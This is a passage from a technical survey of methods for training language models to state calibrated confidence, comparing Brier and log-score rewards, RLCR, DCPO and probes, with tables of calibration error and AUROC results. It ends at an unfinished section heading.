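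"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" trained GPT-3 only on addition and subtraction, then tested it on two other groups of problems. Problems in the first group had many acceptable answers (such as naming a prime below 208) and were much easier for GPT-3, with a median accuracy of 65% across question types, against 21% in training. On this group, the trained model's Brier loss was 0.22, compared with 0.37 for GPT-3's answer-token probabilities and 0.34 for a constant guess chosen on the training set. On the second group, multiplication and division, the trained model did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and the token probabilities did better than both, at 0.104. The trained model was also underconfident on the easier problems, because it had carried over some of the low confidence it learned in training.

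GPT-3 seems to have drawn on something it already knew. Putting 50 labelled examples in the prompt calibrated it almost as well as fine-tuning did, and 50 examples are too few to teach much about which arithmetic is hard. The fine-tuned GPT-3 also transferred better than a simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format.

Lin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised fine-tuning was easier to run through OpenAI's interface. Researchers can now train open-weight models with any loss, and they no longer need to assign a confidence label to each type of question.

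### A loss over every possible number

*ConfTuner* scores the model against the outcome of each individual answer. The model answers a question and reaches the point where it would write its confidence. At that point it has a probability for every token it could write next. Keep only the tokens for the allowed confidence levels, 0 to *N*, and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If *q*ᵢ is the resulting probability of writing level *i*, and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

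Σᵢ *q*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/*N*)².

This is the Brier loss the model would get on average if it drew its confidence from those probabilities over and over.

Suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right, the questions all look equally hard to it, and it can state a confidence of only 50%, 70% or 90%. The average Brier losses for these three numbers are 0.25, 0.21 and 0.25, the same as for the forecaster with a belief of 0.7. If the model writes them with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, its expected loss is the weighted average, 0.242. Shifting probability to 70% lowers the loss, which reaches its minimum of 0.21 when the model always writes 70%. Splitting the probability evenly between 50% and 90% would give a mean stated confidence of 70% but a loss of 0.25, so matching the true rate only on average does not minimize the loss. If the true chance were 74%, writing 70% would still give the lowest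 loss because it is the nearest available number.

This loss is a smooth function of the model's token probabilities, so its slope can be calculated exactly. Each answer therefore gives feedback on every confidence level, whereas reinforcement learning gives feedback only on the levels the model samples. For example, if all eight answers in a GRPO group are right and state 95% confidence, every reward equals the group's average and the model learns nothing about confidence from that question. But calculating the slope exactly requires each confidence level to be a single token. *ConfTuner* used 0 to 100 for one model and 0 to 9 for two others.

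The training data were 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, with one answer to each. The tests covered HotpotQA and four other sets: school mathematics, trivia, questions with implicit reasoning steps, and questions built around common misconceptions. The averages over all five were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
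| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

Training on HotpotQA reduced Qwen's ECE on that same task only from 0.63 to 0.42. The theorem describes the minimum of the loss, and training can stop far short of it, so the proof doesn't guarantee good calibration in practice.

For Llama, training mostly improved the scale of the stated confidences. The untrained model's P(True), the probability it gives to "True" when asked about its own answer, already ranked answers about as well as the trained confidence did (an average AUROC of 0.669 against 0.674), but its ECE was 0.343. This is consistent with training mainly teaching the model to state what its token probabilities already indicated. However, P(True) did clearly better than the trained confidence on trivia and clearly worse on the misconception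 questions, so the trained confidence is not simply a copy of P(True).

*ConfTuner* also used the trained Llama to estimate confidence in answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose weights the researchers couldn't train. Llama's estimates had an average ECE of 0.097, against 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence, and a slightly higher AUROC (0.628 against 0.595). Prompting GPT-4o three times and averaging its stated confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC still, 0.641, but an ECE of 0.150. A second model's estimates can help warn users that GPT-4o may be wrong, but they don't make GPT-4o's stated confidence match its internal beliefs any better.

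### A log reward for the confidence tokens

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning and the log score. The model first writes an answer, which the training treats as part of the question. It then writes a whole number from 0 to 10, which is converted to a probability *c*. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, *c* is kept between 0.001 and 0.999. The reward is log *c* for a right answer and log(1 − *c*) for a wrong one, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A response that ignores the required format gets a penalty of −3. The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a predecessor of GRPO, and it reinforces only the confidence tokens.

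An earlier method, *SaySelf* (2024), combined reinforcement learning with a Brier reward. It first fine-tuned the model on written summaries of how its sampled lines of reasoning disagreed, so that the model would explain its doubts as well as state its confidence as a number.

Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, gave these results on held-out questions:

| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC |
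|---|---|---|
| Stated, before training | 0.346 | 0.586 |
| Answer-token probabilities | 0.316 | 0.780 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.113 | 0.821 |
| Trained probe | **0.019** | 0.817 |
| Stated, after training | 0.023 | **0.859** |

Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. It can change even when training rewards only the confidence tokens, because the same weights produce the answers. In *ConfTuner*, for example, Llama's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 33.2% on HotpotQA and from 71.1% to 66.8% on the implicit-reasoning questions.

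The table makes the comparison with the probe look clearer than it is. The probe had the lower ECE on three other models and a newer Llama, and on Gemma-2-9B its AUROC matched that of the trained confidence. The probe was also tested on different answers, because Bani-Harouni and colleagues prompted the model differently when it didn't have to state a confidence. For Qwen2.5-3B, the different prompt lowered accuracy from 42% to 25%, so the two AUROC figures for that model are for different tasks.

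The difference is clearer in transfer to other subjects. On medical exam questions, the trivia-trained model's ECE was 0.115, compared with 0.448 before training, and its AUROC was 0.665, compared with 0.508. The probe's ECE was 0.210 and its AUROC was 0.551. On commonsense questions, the trained model's AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but its ECE didn't improve (0.282 before training, 0.293 after). So some of what the model learned about its own reliability carried over to new subjects, though much less than its near-perfect trivia results would suggest.

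### Choosing the loss, the training method and the scale

The two papers' results don't show which method is better. The log reward's best results come from a model trained and tested on the same trivia set, while *ConfTuner* was tested on that set but not trained on it. On unfamiliar questions, AUROC is similar, at roughly 0.57 to 0.70 for Llama under *ConfTuner*'s Brier loss and 0.64 to 0.67 under the log reward.

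The log and Brier scoring rules are both proper, but they differ near certainty. Under the Brier loss, a model choosing between 9 and 10 out of 10 should write 10 whenever its chance of being right is above 95%, the midpoint between the two. Under the clipped log reward, a wrong answer gets a reward of log 0.001, or −6.9, at 10 and −2.3 at 9. The expected rewards for writing 9 and 10 are equal when the chance of being right is about 97.8%, so the model should write 10 only above that threshold. The log reward therefore discourages confident mistakes more, which is attractive in fields such as medicine.

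It also makes training more sensitive to grading errors. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference passed a threshold, so a long but correct reply could be marked wrong. One such reply with a stated confidence of 10 out of 10 loses as much reward as about 66 correct replies at 9 out of 10 lose in total. If the grader wrongly rejected 3% of correct answers, a model that was always right would maximize its reward by never stating 10, so its stated confidence would in effect reflect the grader's reliability.

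Reinforcement learning works poorly when the model starts out writing almost the same number every time. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses to mathematics problems. The paper also proves that the push toward any number during training is proportional to how often the model already writes it. Suppose the model chooses between 95% and 40%, and 40% is the better report. The push toward 40% is then proportional to the product of the two numbers' frequencies. If the model writes each half the time, that product is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it writes 95% in 99 of every 100 responses, the product is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the push is about 25 times weaker.

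Sampling makes this worse, because a number with a 1% chance turns up in only about one in thirteen groups of eight samples. *ConfTuner* avoids sampling, but its push on unlikely numbers is still weak, because its expected loss is the negative of the quantity in the proof, the expected Brier reward over the possible numbers. The weak push may be part of the reason Qwen remained so overconfident.

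Wang and colleagues reran the log-reward method on Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, after ordinary RLVR training on mathematics. Average ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.169 on mathematics and from 0.515 to 0.240 on general questions. Both are large improvements, but the errors are still much higher than the 0.023 on trivia.

The remedy is a supervised stage before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 answers per question and gives each one a target confidence halfway between its own outcome (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the question's success rate. On a question that the model solves 40% of the time, right answers get 70% and wrong ones 20%, which still averages 40%. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target, so the model practises writing low numbers as often as high ones. After this stage, the log-reward method reached an ECE of 0.143 and an AUROC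 of 0.870 on mathematics, the latter up from 0.811. The supervised stage was not enough on its own. It greatly reduced ECE on general questions, but AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612, so the model had become less confident without getting any better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

A model can state its confidence in numbers or words, and using a coarse scale adds little to the Brier loss. With levels from 0 to 10, the nearest level is never more than 0.05 from the true chance, which adds at most 0.0025 to the loss. Five words covering 20 percentage points each add at most 0.01, and three equal bands add at most 0.028, provided the reader takes each word to mean the middle of its band. The differences in experiments are also modest. Lin and colleagues found numbers better on one test set and words better on the other, and meaningless labels such as "john" and "sam" worked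 slightly better than "low" and "high". On Llama, *ConfTuner* had an ECE of 0.041 with percentages and 0.061 with single digits.

Three words rank answers somewhat less well than percentages because they create so many ties. When Wang and colleagues trained the answer and the confidence together (a method called RLCR), AUROC on mathematics was 0.736 with "low", "medium" and "high" and 0.818 with percentages. On general questions, though, the words had a lower ECE (0.241) than the percentages (0.328). The stronger argument for numbers is that everyone reads "70%" the same way. A model trained to write numbers can still use words when a user prefers them. After training on percentages alone, *ConfTuner*'s Llama had an average AUROC of 0.651 when asked for one of three words.

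The costs differ far more than the results do:

| Method | Answers sampled for training | Reported training time |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | About 10,000, or 100 per question type | Not reported |
| *SaySelf* | 9,000,000, or 100 per question | 2 hours on four GPUs |
| *ConfTuner* | 2,000, or one per question | 4 minutes on four GPUs |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | New answers throughout training | 7 days on one GPU |

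The figures for *SaySelf* come from *ConfTuner*'s comparison. All these methods need a way to mark the answers, using a program, a reference answer or another model. For a short factual answer with a single confidence, it makes sense to try the differentiable Brier loss first, since a run takes only minutes. Reinforcement learning is worth the extra compute when the model has to reason about its confidence before stating it, or when it expresses confidence throughout a longer text.

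### Confidence in longer texts

A paragraph may contain a dozen claims, some hedged and some not, so there is no single number to score. *Linguistic Calibration of Language Models* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scores a reader's predictions instead. The model writes a paragraph, and the reader, who is told to ignore outside knowledge, uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the log of the probability the reader gave to the true answer. If a paragraph says that a dish is 60% likely to be sushi and 30% likely to be sashimi, and the answer is sashimi, the reward is about log 0.3.

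"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. The first stage sampled several paragraphs on each topic, had a stronger model merge them into one with hedges that reflected how often each claim appeared, and fine-tuned Llama on these summaries to teach it to hedge. The second stage used reinforcement learning with the log reward. Two small models stood in for the reader, one listing the answers the paragraph offered and the other assigning them probabilities. Human readers later made better-calibrated forecasts from the trained model's paragraphs than from those of a model trained only to be factual, and the forecasts were at least as accurate.

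This is confidence-only training in a looser sense, because reinforcement learning here changes the whole text. The reward contains no separate bonus for a correct claim, but a paragraph scores well only if it leads the reader to the true answer. A model scored on confidence in its own answer can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it, whereas under this reward a paragraph that never mentions the right answer scores very badly, even if it expresses little confidence.

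The hedging also transferred to writing biographies, a task outside the training data, where both the calibration and the accuracy of individual claims improved. Some of the gain in accuracy probably came from vagueness. Band and colleagues note that their models made more claims that were true but imprecise, and a checker that counts true claims scores "he worked in motor racing" the same as the name of his team.

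### When a separate classifier is enough

If a program will use the confidence score, a separate classifier is often good enough. A company that wants to send doubtful answers to a human reviewer needs scores that rank answers well on its own kind of questions, and it can train a probe on a few thousand graded answers without changing the model. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' tests on trivia, the probe had a lower ECE than the trained model's stated confidence. On a set of questions with several right answers each, the probe's ECE was somewhat higher (0.112 against 0.082), even though the researchers had trained both methods on that set. *ConfTuner* made a closer comparison by freezing Llama and training only a new output layer to give the confidence. When that layer started from the model's original weights, it reached an average AUROC of 0.656 and an ECE of 0.131, against 0.674 and 0.108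 for training the model itself. That difference would matter in few applications. The main risk is that the questions will change, since the probe trained on trivia fell almost to chance on medical questions.

However, a probe doesn't change what the model says. If the probe gives 40%, the model will still tell the user it is 95% sure and write the rest of its reply as though that were true. Making the model honest requires changing the stated confidence itself.

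Training a model's stated confidence changes the number it gives, but the change may be superficial. Fine-tuning could in effect build a probe inside the network and connect it to the confidence tokens, leaving the rest of the model's behavior unchanged. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) gives some support to this idea. After calibration training, the model stated low confidence on most of its errors, and highly confident errors became more than ten times rarer. The paper's analysis of the network suggests that the underlying signal was there before training, and that training changed a late step that translates it into a stated number.

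Some evidence suggests that the training changes more than the confidence tokens. When asked to express uncertainty in its reply, *ConfTuner*'s Llama wrote phrases such as "I'm fairly certain", although it had been trained only on percentages. GPT-4o converted these phrases into numbers, which ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.624 for the untrained model. Training that affected only the choice of particular digits wouldn't have produced this improvement.

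The evidence from behaviour is weaker. When instructed to revise any answer it had rated below 50%, the trained Qwen improved its accuracy from 28.3% to 29.3% on HotpotQA and from 40.9% to 42.5% on the misconception questions, while the untrained model got slightly worse on both. But because the model was instructed to act on its stated confidence, these gains don't show that it would check low-confidence answers unprompted, as a model that believed its stated confidence would.

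## Training the answer and the confidence together

Training reasoning models with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) tends to leave them far too confident. Developers can correct the confidence afterwards, or they can include it in the same reward as the answer, so that the model learns to judge its solutions while it learns to produce them. Damani and colleagues took the second approach in Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), which gives a reward for a correct answer and subtracts a Brier loss for the stated confidence.

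### Why paying only for correct answers makes a model overconfident

RLVR gives no reward for admitting doubt, so a model maximizes its reward by always guessing, even when the guess has only a 2% chance of being right. The reward also doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so training never corrects a number that is too high. After RLVR on multi-step questions, Damani and colleagues' model stated a confidence between 85% and 100% for almost every answer. Its ECE was 0.37, the same as that of a model with equal accuracy that always stated 100%.

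Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that token probabilities rise too. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult American school competition. The average confidence implied by its token probabilities rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They argue that this happens because a model earns the most reward on a question by putting all its probability on one correct response. But spreading the probability over several correct responses would earn just as much, so the reward doesn't require this concentration.

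*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues at Amazon, identifies a different obstacle. RLVR can only reinforce what the model already produces, and hardly any of the responses they sampled before training expressed doubt. They measured confidence as the probability of the token that gives the model's decision, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe". They sampled 64 responses per question from three sizes of Qwen3, and that token's probability was above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses.

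To find out why, they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to a different decision. The decision changed in 92% to 100% of cases, and the new decision token's probability was again close to 1. The test is crude because the borrowed reasoning was about a different question, but it suggests that by the time the model writes its decision, the token's probability reflects only what the reasoning concluded and carries little information about whether the reasoning was sound.

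Yaldiz and colleagues also compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on correct decisions without reasoning. On commonsense questions, fine-tuning lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.168 to 0.060 and raised its accuracy from 80.5% to 81.3%. GRPO raised accuracy more, to 83.8%, but lowered the ECE only to 0.148. The same pattern appeared in content moderation.

The study changed both the training objective and whether the model reasons before deciding, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, or that supervised training is inherently better for calibration. Fine-tuning on the correct label maximises the logarithm of the probability the model gives that label. This is the log score, so it directly encourages honest probabilities, unlike the 1-or-0 reward. The fine-tuned model also decides without reasoning first, so the probability of its decision token can still reflect its uncertainty.

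### How RLCR scores an output

RLCR prompts the model for four things in order: its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what could be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Each part has its own pair of tags, and a separate format reward encourages the model to include all four.

If the model states confidence *q*, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². Four outputs would score as follows:

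| Output | Correctness | Brier loss | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% confident | 1 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Right, 30% confident | 1 | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Wrong, 30% confident | 0 | 0.3² = 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Wrong, 90% confident | 0 | 0.9² = 0.81 | −0.81 |

If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected Brier loss is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², as before. Subtracting this from the expected correctness reward, *p*, leaves

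*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the best confidence to state is therefore *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and 0 for a deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that other bounded proper scores can give the same guarantee if the reward for correctness is large enough, but that the log score can't, because its penalty has no limit.

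The table also shows that the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer grows with the stated confidence *q*. The difference is 2*q*, so it is 1.80 at 90% confidence but only 0.60 at 30%. When a model states an honest low confidence on a hard problem, solving it therefore adds little reward, whereas RLVR gives the same reward for every success.

### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 altered HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third included only one, and a third included neither, so the model had to detect when it lacked the information to answer. The main test used 1,000 ordinary HotpotQA questions with nothing missing, and a further test used six unfamiliar datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

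| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, then confidence only | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 | 52.8% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
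| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 points below RLVR's, within the margin of error of about 3 points. The separate classifier was a 7-billion-parameter model that read the question and the RLVR model's solution, then estimated the chance that the solution was right. It came close to RLCR on HotpotQA but was much worse at ranking answers to unfamiliar questions. A simple probe on the RLVR model did worse still, with an ECE of 0.38 on unfamiliar questions.

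Confidence-only training started from the finished RLVR model and applied the Brier reward only to the analysis and the stated number. It corrected the average level of confidence but did not make the number much more informative about which answers were correct. One likely reason is that the RLVR model already wrote nearly the same number every time.

RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets averages very different results. On TriviaQA it was 0.06. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, RLCR's accuracy was 12.1% and its ECE was 0.34, which implies an average stated confidence of roughly 46%. On commonsense questions, it was right 91.3% of the time with an ECE of 0.30, which implies an average confidence of only about 61%. RLVR's ECE there was much lower, at 0.09, because its near-certainty suited an easy test. RLCR's confidence rose as the questions got easier, but not nearly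 enough. It seems to have stayed close to the model's success rate on the altered training questions, about 44%.

The gains also depend on the model. RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, but from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, an open model from another developer.

#### Mathematics and the supervised warm-up

In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 problems from Big-Math, a large math dataset, keeping only those with numerical answers so that a program could grade them reliably. RLCR was about as accurate as RLVR (72.7% against 72.9%) and cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The separate classifier had the same ECE as RLCR but was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

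RLCR's written analyses of mathematics problems were often generic, so the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, check 500 solutions step by step. They used these checks for a short stage of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen before starting RLCR. AUROC on mathematics rose to 0.78, but accuracy on unfamiliar subjects fell from 50.9% with RLCR alone to 43.8%.

The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field, which made it look as though it had forgotten some of what it knew. This was apparently a habit from its mathematics training. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%, but it also reversed part of the calibration gain, raising ECE on unfamiliar subjects from 0.18 to 0.21.

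#### Whether the written analysis matters

RLCR differs from RLVR both in its reward and in asking the model to write about its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues separated the two by adding the analysis to the RLVR model's prompt and removing it from RLCR's:

| Model | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar ECE | Tokens per HotpotQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.46 | 92 |
| RLVR with analysis | 0.34 | 0.39 | 224 |
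| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.26 | 113 |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 249 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. The analysis also helps but more than doubles the length of the output, so a developer concerned about cost could reasonably drop it. The RLCR model tested without the analysis had still learned to write one during training, so the comparison doesn't show how a model trained without it would perform.

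To test whether the analyses contain useful information, the researchers trained classifiers to predict correctness from RLCR's outputs, with the stated confidence removed, and compared them with classifiers trained on RLVR's outputs. The analyses helped classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but a 7-billion-parameter classifier did about as well without them, apparently because it was capable enough to find the same signs of error in the solution itself.

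#### Confidence in rival answers

If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidences in different answers should add up to no more than 1. Damani and colleagues sampled several responses to each question, averaged the confidence given to each distinct answer, and added up the averages. RLCR's totals clustered around 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on unfamiliar questions, though by less than RLVR's. The model's confidences in different answers are therefore not yet consistent with each other, even though it usually gives similar confidences when it re-analyses the same answer.

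### Deriving the same reward from when to answer

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) start from the question of when a model should answer at all and reach the same formula, a correctness reward minus an equally weighted Brier loss. Their derivation gives a reason for a formula that can otherwise look arbitrary.

They start from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who argue that grading by accuracy alone teaches models to guess. The prompt gives the model a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). Answering then has an expected reward of

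*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.2 by answering, and one with an 80% chance would expect to gain 0.2.

Wu and colleagues first trained a model this way, drawing a new threshold for each question, but the method failed. The model abstained about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It refused too many questions even when wrong answers carried no penalty, and it still answered some questions wrongly at the strictest threshold.

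So they asked the model for a confidence *q* instead and applied the threshold themselves, counting the response as an answer if *q* was at least *t* and as an abstention otherwise. They also rescaled the rewards to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2*t* − 1 for an abstention, which limits the penalties without changing when the model should answer.

Now suppose that every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A response with confidence *q* counts as an answer at all thresholds below *q*, and as an abstention at the rest. The abstentions contribute the area under 2*t* − 1 between *q* and 1, which is *q* − *q*². The average rewards are therefore

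- right answer: *q* + (*q* − *q*²) = 2*q* − *q*² = 1 − (1 − *q*)²
- wrong answer: −*q* + (*q* − *q*²) = −*q*²

These are exactly RLCR's rewards. The derivation also gives an intuitive reason for a model to state its true probability of being right. If that probability is 70% and the model states 90%, it answers at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, where it would do better to abstain. If it states 50%, it abstains at thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7, where it should have answered.

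Other assumptions about the thresholds give other proper scores. If most users either don't mind mistakes at all or can hardly tolerate any, the average becomes a clipped log score. So choosing a scoring rule amounts to deciding which users' tolerance for error matters most.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE that avoids sorting answers into groups:

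| Model | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before this training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| Trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| Trained on correctness minus Brier loss | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| Critic of a PPO-trained model | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 |

The small model was far better than GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at ranking its own answers, although it solved many fewer problems. The comparison somewhat favours the small model, because it had trained on this kind of problem and on stating its confidence, while the researchers only prompted GPT-5.

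PPO already trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward from the text so far. Because the critic minimises the squared error against the outcome, it learns to estimate the chance of success without additional training. Its estimates were the best calibrated of all those compared on these problems.

On SimpleQA, a non-mathematical benchmark, training raised the model's AUROC from 0.561 to 0.704 and cut its smoothed ECE from 0.821 to 0.459. The paper presents this as comparable with leading models, and Google's 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro did have an error of 0.451. But the small model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so its average stated confidence must still have been around 50%. It had become better at recognising its weaker answers, even outside mathematics, but had learned very little about how likely those answers were to be wrong.

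The researchers also had the model state a confidence for each step of a solution, although training graded only the final answer. Multiplying the step confidences gave a well-calibrated overall confidence but encouraged the model to inflate each one, since ten steps at 80% multiply to about 11%. Using the lowest step confidence as the overall confidence worked better, because the model then had to mark at least one step as doubtful. With GPT-5 judging each step, this version's AUROC for individual steps was 0.788, compared with 0.617 before training.

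### Whether one shared reward costs accuracy

Ma and colleagues argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, stating 95% confidence when it is right and 85% when it is wrong. Its average confidence is 90% but its accuracy is 50%, so calibration training should lower its confidence. One way to do that is to make the 85% responses more frequent, which reduces accuracy because those responses are wrong. They prove that the same conflict arises for any overconfident model whose right answers tend to have higher confidence than its wrong ones.

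The conflict is limited because the proof in the main text treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed. In the example, if the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 60%, its average confidence would rise to 91%, but the gap between the two would shrink from 40 points to 31. The proof also doesn't contradict the guarantee for RLCR, which covers only where the reward is highest, not how training gets there.

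Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) trains the answer and the confidence in the same run but rewards them separately. The reasoning and answer tokens get the usual reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The confidence tokens get a penalty equal to the distance between the stated confidence and a target, which combines that answer's outcome with the fraction of correct answers in the sampled group. The group's success rate is a much steadier signal than a single outcome, and GRPO already computes it.

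Averaged over five mathematics tests, with Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no confidence requested | 60.4% | 0.248 (token probabilities) |
| GRPO, confidence requested | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's accuracy was 4.3 points above RLCR's, and merging DCPO's two rewards removed most of that advantage. But RLCR's loss of accuracy looks much smaller when compared with a GRPO model that also had to state a confidence. Asking for the confidence lowered the GRPO model's accuracy by 3 points, and RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by at most another 0.9 points.

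DCPO's confidence reward isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose its target gives equal weight to whether the answer is right and to the model's success rate on the question, and the model solves the question 70% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are right. The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Because the penalty is the absolute error, the model does best by always reporting the more common target, 0.85, even though its honest confidence is 0.70. The paper's theorem about optimal calibration assumes a strictly proper score, so it doesn't cover the reward used in the experiments. Squared error on the same target would fix this, because the best report would then be the average target, 0.70.

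Yaldiz and colleagues also separated the two goals, but for token probabilities. They applied GRPO to every token except the decision token, which they trained toward certainty after a correct decision and toward an even split among the options after a wrong one. On commonsense questions, ECE for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.148 with GRPO to 0.106, while accuracy fell from 83.8% to 82.4%. This target is also biased upward. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the average target is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. This bias may partly explain why models given plain supervised training were usually still better calibrated.

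#### Conflicting results for the same reward

Several groups have compared the correctness reward with the same reward minus a Brier loss, and they disagree about what is lost by adding the Brier term. Lee and Lee (2026) repeated the comparison on three models in *RL-ARC* while testing their own method.

| Study | Model | Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, with Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
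| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Three mathematics sets | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | Six mathematics sets | 56.9% | 54.8% |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | Six mathematics sets | 66.6% | 66.0% |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | Six mathematics sets | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| Ma and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 70.5% | 75.5% |

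The last two rows use the same competition but show opposite results. Neither is strong evidence on its own, because an AIME year has only 30 problems and a 7-point difference is about two of them. The two rows also use different models and training algorithms.

Difficulty could explain some of the losses. On the three easier sets in Ma and colleagues' tests, RLCR beat the GRPO model that also stated its confidence, and it lost only on the two AIME years. We would expect this if the reward for solving a problem shrinks as the model's confidence falls. Their coding results also fit, since RLCR solved 26.7% of one set of competition programming problems against GRPO's 32.0%, but the two scored nearly the same on a much easier set. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wu's model improved on problems that were clearly hard. Standard GRPO also divides each group's rewards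 by their spread, which should partly offset the smaller rewards on hard problems.

Results also conflict on whether to separate the rewards. Damani's confidence-only training did worse than RLCR, while Ma's separate rewards did better. But Damani's training began after RLVR had already pushed nearly every stated confidence toward 100%, whereas Ma trained confidence from the start. This difference suggests that training confidence alongside the answer matters more than using one reward for both. A direct test would compare RLCR with a separated Brier reward, using the same starting model and prompt.

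Separate classifiers have equally mixed results. In Lee and Lee's tests of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, a classifier had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.76 for RLCR. Ma's classifier reached only 0.575, but it had much less information because its only inputs were statistics about token probabilities.

### Adding a confidence in the reasoning

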